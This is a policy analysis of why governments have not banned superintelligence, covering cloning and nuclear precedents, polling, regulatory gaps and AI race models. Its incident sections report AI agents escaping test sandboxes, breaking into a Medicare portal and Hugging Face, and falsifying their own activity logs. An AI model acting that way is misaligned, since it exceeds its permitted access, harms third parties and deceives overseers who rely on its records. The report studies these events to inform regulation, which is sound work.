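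Uncertainty about when superintelligence might arrive is a reason to avoid a law that is expensive from its first day, such as a pause on all training above 10^25 operations, but a poor reason to have no law, because the early forecasts might be right. Suppose a government would need three years to pass a ban, write tests and hire inspectors. If it waited until most experts agreed that superintelligence was two years away, it would finish a year late even if the experts were right.

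### Bans on human cloning and nuclear weapons

Legislatures sometimes act against things that nobody has made yet, and some countries have banned human reproductive cloning on that basis. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. The next year, the Council of Europe adopted a protocol against "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*.

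National bans followed more slowly. The Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban*, written between 2002 and 2006, when the United Nations had 191 members, reported that fewer than 30 countries had a ban. By November 2007 the number had passed 50, according to a UN University report described in Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*. None of those countries had a human cloning industry, and nobody has ever confirmed the birth of a cloned person.

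These governments acted on evidence that cloning might be close. *Legal and Ethical Approaches to Stem Cell and Cloning Research* (2021) attributes their action to Dolly's birth and well-publicised plans to clone people, including one by members of the Raelian cult. In Britain the trigger was a High Court ruling in November 2001 that the country's embryo law didn't cover embryos made by cloning. Within three weeks Parliament had passed a short act to fill the gap. Both bills to ban superintelligence also followed an alarming event, reaching their legislatures about two months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

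Most countries never banned human cloning. Ten years after Dolly, only about a quarter of the UN's members had banned it, and the United States, which had the scientists to attempt it, was not among them. Members of Congress from both parties proposed restrictions, but none became law, according to The New Atlantis' *Part Four*. Talks on a binding treaty failed because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It is therefore normal for a country to have no law, even on a practice that few governments defend.

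Nuclear weapons had existed since 1945, so their history is evidence only about the claim that countries ignore what they don't make themselves. Latin American states agreed to a regional ban in 1967. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and more than 180 states without nuclear weapons have since joined it and promised not to acquire them. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty that bans the weapons outright. It took effect in January 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

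These precedents show that a country can ban something it neither has nor makes, but a ban on superintelligence would be harder to agree on for three reasons:

- Cloning is easy to define. The British act of 2001 made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. Drafters still disagree about where superintelligence begins.
- Hardly anyone expected to make money from cloned babies, so a ban cost almost nothing. A company might pursue superintelligence by improving the same models it sells to customers.
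- Inspectors can look for enriched uranium and the plants that make it. They can also find a large data centre, but its appearance doesn't show whether the chips are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered its members help with civilian nuclear power in return for their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Nobody has yet made a comparable offer on AI to countries without frontier developers.

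### Rules that come too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments could easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Politicians often cite only the first half of the dilemma, as a reason to wait. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, wanted to test AI before regulating it, according to *The global race for AI* (Barfield, 2025). If governments were really waiting for information, they would pay to get it, decide in advance what finding would make them legislate, and act on that finding. Britain has paid, through its AI Security Institute (AISI). But Narayan's promise to "legislate wherever necessary" doesn't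 specify what would make a law necessary. When AI agents broke out of their tests in 2026 and AISI warned that AI might outpace human control, the government responded with a narrow amendment on incidents, more money for AISI and a plan for international talks.

Dependence on the technology is growing, even inside government. When a reporter asked Narayan in December 2026 about a claim that officials were using AI to write policy papers, he replied that he wanted public servants to leave the basic research and writing to the latest technology, according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. Each office that comes to rely on frontier models makes it harder to pause new ones. The Center for Genetics and Society describes a similar hope among some advocates of human cloning, who wanted to produce a clone before a global ban because they expected opposition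 to weaken once one existed.

Regulating most technologies late is difficult but possible. Governments removed lead from petrol after decades of use, for example. If people lost control of a superintelligence, they might have no later chance to correct the mistake, so the risk of regulating too late deserves more weight here than it does for most inventions.

Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to reverse. A legislature that knows little about a technology has good reason to make its law temporary, but that does not justify having no law. It could follow his advice by passing a narrow ban that expires unless it votes to renew it.

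### Regulators without staff or access

To enforce a ban, a government needs inspectors who understand frontier models and can examine them. Few governments have such people, and a law that nobody can enforce achieves little. On this view, governments should build expertise before they legislate.

Governments are short of money and experts for overseeing AI. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the American testing body, CAISI, at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. Representative Lori Trahan's office puts it at $15 million. Either figure is very small compared with what frontier developers spend. Poorer countries have greater difficulties. The Tony Blair Institute says regulators there have too few experts, partly because skilled people emigrate. By March 2024, only seven African countries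 had drafted a national AI strategy, and none had comprehensive AI regulation.

A lack of expertise doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the governments with the most expertise were not the first to legislate. Britain has no frontier law despite AISI's experts, while California passed one and sends its incident reports to an emergency services office. Regulators with limited resources can also enforce some rules. In July 2024, a Nigerian regulator fined Meta $220 million for breaking the country's data protection rules.

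Lack of access to models is a weaker excuse for not legislating, because it largely results from having no law. Parliament could give AISI a right to examine models instead of letting the companies decide whether to grant access.

A poor country with few staff is right not to waste money on an inspectorate for an industry it doesn't have. But a short criminal prohibition needs few inspectors until somebody seems to be breaking it.

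### Fear of losing growth or security

Advanced AI could bring economic growth and military strength. A country that stopped its own developers would give up some of both while its rivals continued. Ministers who believe this conclude that they shouldn't restrict development.

British ministers have made the economic argument openly. The day before Alex Sobel presented his bill to ban superintelligence, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that Britain should not be a country that "watches the next technological revolution happen elsewhere". Three months later he said he was "incredibly worried" about human extinction, but he seems to regard the danger as a further reason to build. LBC reports that he also told Times Radio that Britain could reduce the risks in the long term only if it built the technology at home.

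In the United States, the security argument is more prominent. President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority. According to the Associated Press, he has written that the only "guardrails" AI needs are a strong and smart president.

If these fears were the main cause, governments with large AI industries would oppose a ban but accept measures that place little burden on developers. That describes Britain and the United States well. The fears don't explain why countries with no AI industry, which have much less to lose, have not passed a ban either.

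The strength of the economic objection to a law depends on what the law would stop. In a statement quoted in BGR's *Brits Want To Ban 'Smarter-Than-Human' AI*, 16 British lawmakers argued that specialised AI for science and medicine brings growth without superintelligence. A narrow ban could still let a company develop a system that designs medicines. The American pause would also stop work on many ordinary frontier models, so the economic objection to it is much stronger. The security argument assumes that a government could control the superintelligence it had raced to build.

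### Existing law as a substitute

Narayan claimed at the Labour conference that Britain doesn't need a new law because existing law already forbids what it would ban. According to Breese, he argued that copyright law already forbids anyone to build a frontier language model on the transformer, the design behind today's leading models. He therefore saw no point in passing a bill "for the sake of doing a bill".

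John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought the minister had overstated the position. A developer may lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed, so copyright makes training expensive but does not forbid it. A developer that uses other people's work without permission is more likely to be sued by the owners than to face a criminal charge.

British copyright law also has little effect on training abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. If Narayan were right, Sobel's ban would add nothing to British law, so the government would lose little by supporting it.

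Other countries rely on existing law for more ordinary harms. India has used its laws on defamation, privacy, copyright and cybercrime against misuse of generative AI, according to Barfield. In Kenya, courts allowed former Facebook moderators to bring a $1.6 billion claim under labour law, the Tony Blair Institute reports. For harms like these, a country may reasonably decide it doesn't need an AI act. But these existing laws mostly apply after someone has suffered harm, and would not make it illegal to build a superintelligence.

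### Waiting for larger powers

A ban in one small country would barely reduce the danger while American and Chinese companies carried on, so its government might prefer to wait for an international agreement. In his October speech, Narayan said that developers now distribute increasingly capable models openly, which makes it "impossible to be an isolated island".

Britain may be waiting for other countries before it adopts stricter safety rules, but it isn't waiting for a worldwide ban. If it were, it would be asking for one and preparing laws to enforce it. It is instead seeking an agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to conclude at the G20 summit on 27–28 November 2027. *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, in International Business Times UK, lists the four safeguards he has proposed: human control, openness about risks, independent checks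 and public benefit. None of them limits how capable a system may become.

Supporters of Sobel's bill think Britain should act first. The guest commentary for RUSI proposes that Britain prohibit superintelligence at home and then persuade other states to do the same. The lawmakers who wrote to Burnham, who according to Stan included 15 former ministers, also asked for a "coalition of the willing". States have acted without the great powers before, as with the nuclear ban treaty and the EU's AI Act. In October, according to LBC, Narayan told reporters that Britain would go further than its allies where public safety required it.

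The problem for many countries is that they have not been invited to join international efforts to govern AI. The Tony Blair Institute counts seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance outside the United Nations, and 118 countries belong to none of them. A government in that position can reasonably expect its own ban to have little effect, though it could still press for a treaty at the UN. The United States and China can't make this argument in the same way, because they have no larger power to wait for.

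### Company lobbying and public opinion

AI companies could lose a great deal of money under a ban, and they can pay to influence legislators. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. In August 2025, a political fund called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. These figures don't show how much the industry spent to oppose limits on superintelligence, because US disclosure forms don't break down spending by bill.

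Better evidence comes from rules that were weakened or failed after companies objected. In March 2024, India's IT ministry told companies to get government permission before releasing unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models. Barfield reports that Perplexity and other AI firms attacked the requirement, and that the ministry soon replaced it with a request for disclaimers. In California, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 before Governor Newsom vetoed it. Neither case proves that lobbying was decisive, since both governments also had economic reasons to back down.

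AI companies don't always get the laws they want. The US Senate overwhelmingly rejected a ban on state AI laws that much of the industry supported, and Anthropic has not yet persuaded Congress to pass its own bill. Lobbying also can't explain why countries with no AI industry have no law on superintelligence.

If lobbying had blocked a law that voters wanted, polls should show a gap between public opinion and the law. They do, but the size of the gap depends on the question asked. The American results below come from Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Slashdot's *Most Britons Back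 Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* summarises a YouGov poll in Britain. A Ukrainian report, irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, covers a six-country survey that the research firm Public First ran for Politico.

| Poll | Who answered | What the poll asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered US voters, September 2026 | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% opposed |
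| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until proven safe and controllable, or never |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | No AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
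| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | The temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of powerful AI | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Public First, in irtafax | More than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries, September 2026 | Pause more powerful AI, or continue | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
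| YouGov, in Slashdot | 2,344 British adults | A ban on "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |

Support for the temporary ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. Many voters seem to want assurance that people will stay in control, and will accept a ban if the only alternative is no regulation.

Some poll questions are also easy to agree with. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73% of Britons favoured halting the "quick development" of superintelligence, but someone who only wanted slower development might have said yes. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for limits on superintelligence, so their questions are worth checking with particular care. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that people choose to join, which may not represent all voters.

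The clearest mismatch between opinion and law in the United States concerns rules for frontier AI. When the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, 78% chose standards and 8% chose no regulation. Congress has passed no such standards. Lobbying may help explain that, and so may electoral incentives. In an AP-NORC survey (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. But few thought either party had an advantage on AI, so a party that passed a law couldn't count on gaining votes for it.

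Republican legislators have less reason to act than Democrats. In the Public First survey, 44% of 2024 Trump voters supported a pause and 40% opposed one. Nearly half of these Trump voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

### How the explanations fit four countries

The rivalry with China and the president's opposition to regulation are the main reasons the United States has no such law. Lobbying probably contributes, and Congress passes few bills on any subject. The country has the developers, and Congress could pay for more experts. Fear of falling behind would justify having no ban only if an American superintelligence would stay under American control, and nobody can yet show that it would.

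Britain's government mainly wants growth and an AI industry that doesn't depend on foreign companies. It also argues that existing law is enough and that the problem needs international agreement. The claim about copyright misdescribes the law. International agreement is needed, but Britain can still legislate for work done on its own territory, especially at Google DeepMind.

Australia, a middle power, has no frontier developer and imports most of its AI, and its government decided in December 2025 to rely on existing laws. On 7 September 2026, Andrew Gee, an independent MP, introduced a private member's bill that would require shutdown mechanisms for certain advanced systems and pause the construction of AI data centres. The lower house has not scheduled further debate, according to the Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check*, and without government support the bill is likely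 to stall there. Importing most of its AI justifies Australia in giving a domestic ban low priority, but it is a poor reason to rely on existing laws now that an American model has broken into an Australian government website.

A low-income country usually has no developer, few specialists and no place in the main international talks. Nigeria and Kenya, which have used existing laws against large technology companies, are somewhat richer than this group. Searches found no published explanation from a low-income government, so the reasons given here are inferred. Such a country would be sensible to spend its limited money on electricity, internet access and data protection before AI inspectors. It could still pass a short prohibition or join a treaty, since either would cost little. Dozens of countries without cloning laboratories or nuclear weapons have already banned cloning or joined nuclear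 weapons treaties.

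## What the gap leaves uncovered

Existing laws gave officials ways to respond to two AI intrusions in 2026, but no official knew of either one in time to stop it. In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and in July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. California, where OpenAI is based, decided that its frontier AI law didn't require the company to report the attack on Hugging Face.

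### Five forms of regulatory gap

A regulatory gap is an activity or harm that no binding rule covers, or that a rule covers without giving anyone the power or means to act. It can take five forms:

- No rule exists. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that no law in force made AI developers tell the public when a model escaped from a test.
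- A rule exists but stops short of the activity. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a frontier model only if it kills or injures someone.
- A rule covers the activity but gives nobody the power to stop it. California's Office of Emergency Services receives large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it can't order a developer to stop using a model because a summary is alarming. The law firm O’Melveny notes that the attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks the rules.
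- Officials have a power but lack the staff or access to use it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can demand documents by subpoena. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI answered with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.
- A rule exists but is not yet in force. Illinois's governor signed a law requiring independent audits of large frontier developers on 6 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, but the audits don't start until 2028.

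These problems need different solutions. More staff might help Bonta's office obtain and examine documents, but would not help with an incident that developers don't have to report.

### The Medicare breach

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme, and one of its websites provides statistics for researchers. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending obtained non-public files from this site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

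OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of agent runs. The company told the Australian government at least 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI reported it.

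Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Press reports mention no legal deadline that the company missed. Australia's Privacy Act requires the organisation that holds the data to give notice of a serious breach, but only when the breach involves personal information. In SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed. The duty therefore probably didn't arise, and if it had, it would have fallen on Services Australia, not OpenAI.

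OpenAI doesn't seem to have had a duty to report the breach in California either, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold. Even if the incident had been reportable, Australia might not have learned of it. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, lets California officials pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention victims or foreign governments.

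If a law had required OpenAI to tell the victim within 72 hours of discovering a breach, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But that law wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed the breach. To shorten those, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents better while they were working.

Australia's Criminal Code makes unauthorised access to restricted data an offence, but a prosecutor must show that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend", and nobody can prosecute a model. The Code does allow a court to hold a company responsible if its culture encouraged or tolerated an offence. A prosecutor might try that argument here, but would still have to link the agent's conduct to OpenAI's staff. Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*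 reported that Australian authorities were considering referring the matter to the police. A breach of contract claim looks weak, because the agent had no account with the portal and OpenAI may never have accepted the portal's terms.

Services Australia could have taken the portal offline, but its own systems had failed to detect the breach. The Australian government had no obvious power to make an American company halt its internal research. In practice, only OpenAI could have stopped the agent, and it would first have had to notice what the agent was doing.

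The Australian government set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI incidents. The prime minister's department leads the review, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency) and the AI Safety Institute. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the directorate also helped with a forensic investigation. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's visits to three other government websites as "entirely normal". But according to the later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The government decided in December 2025 to rely on existing laws, but it now plans an AI safety bill for 2027.

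### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the intruder itself and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests.

| Step | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 19 June, Australian time | 9–13 July |
| Victim learned of it | 11 September, when staff saw OpenAI's email | By 16 July, through its own monitoring |
| OpenAI identified its agents | By 12 August | By 21 July |
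| Public learned of OpenAI's part | 24 September | 21 July |
| First government inquiry announced | September | September |
| Government lawsuit | None reported | 16 November |

The attack injured nobody. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, testified that it "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53's 15-day report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

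The statute excludes only safety tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so the exclusion does not cover its test, contrary to KQED's report. In late August, about two weeks after Snow testified, METR reported that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. That could count as reportable deception if it raised the risk of catastrophe enough.

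Hugging Face could also have filed a report, since California's Office of Emergency Services accepts them from the public through its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review reports from developers but doesn't have to review those from the public. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

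The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's frontier duties about three weeks after the attack. It is unclear whether those duties cover the unreleased model that did most of the hacking. They more plausibly cover GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that also took part.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. That law generally punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. OpenAI's staff told the models to hack inside a closed environment, not to attack another company, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent. OpenAI said it had been in contact with law enforcement.

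Hugging Face would have an easier time with a civil claim for negligence, because it wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI intended the attack. It might also have a claim for breach of contract if OpenAI had accepted its terms of service. Privacy law seems less relevant. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests.

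SB 53 gave no California official express power to halt the tests. Bonta had some influence through an agreement he signed when OpenAI changed its corporate structure in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, describes the agreement as binding and says it required a safety and security review of each model, though by a committee within OpenAI.

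### Who investigated OpenAI, and on what terms

The first detailed outside investigation depended on OpenAI's permission. The company let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, study the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Members of Congress demanded records but received little.

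Bonta announced his own investigation in September and sued in November (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. It also alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or obstructs the public. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

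No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Disclosures from Anthropic and Meta partly support him, but his reply doesn't address the claim that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate.

According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly reported only 27, about a third. IBTimes UK cautions that the higher figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks.

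### The companies' own pauses

Every known training pause in 2026 was a company's own decision. In July, OpenAI paused a pre-release model that had left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. On 18 August, the company announced that it had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning used to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

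The companies also chose when to resume. An AI developer that restarts training doesn't have to convince an official that it has fixed the fault. By comparison, American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, and Boeing could not return it to service until they approved the changes 20 months later.

On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped from a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause, covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. An outside regulator might also have missed the remaining weakness and approved the August restart, but OpenAI would have had to show its evidence to someone who didn't lose money from a delay.

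Companies know their systems better than regulators do and can stop a run without waiting for a hearing. The pauses show that they will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety. But KQED cites a Future of Life Institute assessment which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause at certain danger levels. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused soon afterwards. A government that relies on voluntary restraint therefore can't use a company's published policy to predict what the company will do.

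In September, the legislators who wrote the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois also asked the leading developers to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of AI development, with independent checks. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes the legislators' explanation that progress would probably exceed "the current speed of government action". They didn't see the agreement as a replacement for law.

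### The argument that existing law is enough

A government can punish an AI company under laws that weren't written for AI. Florida had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT before the Hugging Face attack. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims for negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, which can make a defendant owe damages even if it wasn't careless. By November at least eight states were suing the company over harm to ChatGPT users. Criminal law covers deliberate hacking, and the Commerce Department has used export controls to block access to new models.

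On this view, "gap" is a misleading word for legislators' deliberate choice. The history of SB 53 supports this. *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) records that amendments made to meet opponents' concerns dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments also removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covered. After the Hugging Face attack, the Office of Emergency Services said the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

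There were reasons for that choice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a problem much like the Collingridge dilemma and presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Governor Newsom vetoed its stricter predecessor, SB 1047, partly because he thought a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

California learned of the most informative incident of the year from OpenAI's public announcement, and the state's own reporting system gave it no further information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company has since asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would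 have covered the attack. He was running for Congress when he said so. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they had no regrets.

Existing law worked better in the Hugging Face case than in the Medicare case. Bonta's investigators obtained the figure of more than 80 incidents without relying on SB 53's reporting system, and the Unfair Competition Law may let a judge change how OpenAI tests its models. But the penalties may be small. The state seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court instead counted each customer OpenAI misled.

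In Australia, criminal law and breach-notification law did little to help officials learn of the intrusion. That mattered less than it might have because the damage was slight and OpenAI eventually came forward. For incidents of this size, a government could reasonably keep its existing laws and add a short provision requiring developers to tell victims.

### Harm that nobody can compensate

Liability law makes a company more careful by making it pay for the damage it causes. That works when the company can afford to pay and someone is left to receive the money. Hugging Face can repair its servers and claim the cost. If a loss of control killed a very large number of people, the company responsible might be unable to pay, or there might be no one left to compensate.

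Suppose an AI research project has a 1% chance of killing a million people, and courts value each life at $10 million. The damage would be $10 trillion, and the expected harm (damage times probability) would be $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is $10 billion. It therefore has reason to spend only about a tenth as much on prevention as the risk to other people would justify. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance could reduce it, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion, and nobody could bring a claim after a disaster that killed everyone.

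Criminal law may frighten executives more than damages do, because it can send them to prison. But if they believe their project is safe, a prosecutor will find it hard to prove that they intended harm or knowingly took an unjustified risk. A trial would also come after the harm, too late to protect the victims.

Governments can use export controls and emergency powers before a disaster, but export controls leave a developer free to use its model at home. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets an American president block many transactions in an emergency, but only if a substantial part of the threat comes from outside the United States. The act would be poorly suited to a model that a company trains in Texas. A president who believed that disaster was imminent might act anyway and defend the decision in court later. But the president would first have to know about the danger,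 and in both 2026 incidents officials found out afterwards.

The most promising existing remedy is an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. A judge can order a business to end a dangerous activity before anyone gets hurt, and Bonta is asking for such an order. He sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, though courts can act within days in an emergency.

Even a few days could be too long. In the September escape, according to California's complaint, OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. No court or ministry could have intervened in that time. An automatic shutdown would have ended the run sooner. SB 1047 would have required developers to maintain a kill switch, though not necessarily an automatic one, and SB 53 doesn't require any kill switch.

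## How one country's missing rules affect the others

When an American company's agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, no Australian rule for Australian developers could have prevented it. Missing rules in one country can also discourage other governments from making their own. Ministers who expect a rival to keep building superintelligence may conclude that a ban at home would give up the benefits without removing the danger. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sums up this reasoning as "if we don't build it, then they will".

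### A model with two countries

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two equally capable countries each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 10 points and losing 0. If both hold back, each gets 5. A catastrophe takes 100 points from each country, whoever causes it. Its probability is q if one country races and p if both do. When both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 5 points to each before accounting for the risk of catastrophe.

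| This country | The other country | Low risk (q = 2%, p = 4%) | High risk (q = 8%, p = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 5 | 5 |
| Races | Holds back | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Races | Races | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 8 = −8 |

At low risk, a country does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 8 rather than 5 if the other doesn't race, and 1 rather than −2 if the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 5 if neither had raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

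When the risk is high, a country does better to hold back if the other holds back (5 against 2), but to race if the other races (−5 against −8). Mutual restraint is then stable if each country trusts the other to hold back. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

A national ban has different effects in the two cases. At low risk, if one country bans development alone, its payoff falls from 1 to −2, while its rival's rises from 1 to 8. The ban halves the chance of catastrophe, which benefits every other country at the first country's expense. A ban that took effect only once the rival had passed one too would avoid this loss and give both countries 5, as long as each could check what the other was doing.

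When the risk is high, one country's ban can be enough to make its rival hold back too. If the ban convinces the rival that the country will hold back, the rival's best choice is to do the same, and each country's payoff rises from −5 to 5. A statute is more convincing than a minister's promise because repealing it takes time and happens in public. But a statute that exempted the armed forces, as most AI laws do, would not convince the rival.

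The model assumes that both governments know the risk and agree on it. If they disagree, one optimistic government is enough to start a race. The government that believes the low figures will race regardless, and the one that believes the high figures will expect this and race too. The model also assumes that each country is a single decision-maker that chooses once, and that restraint carries no danger.

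### The original race model

Much of the formal work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

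A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), where μ is how much capability matters relative to skipping precautions, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, making the chance of disaster 50%. With five teams, it would be 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both would take every precaution and the chance would be zero.

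In a race between two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate. Learning about rivals' capabilities can raise the risk further, since a leader that knows a competitor is close cuts corners too.

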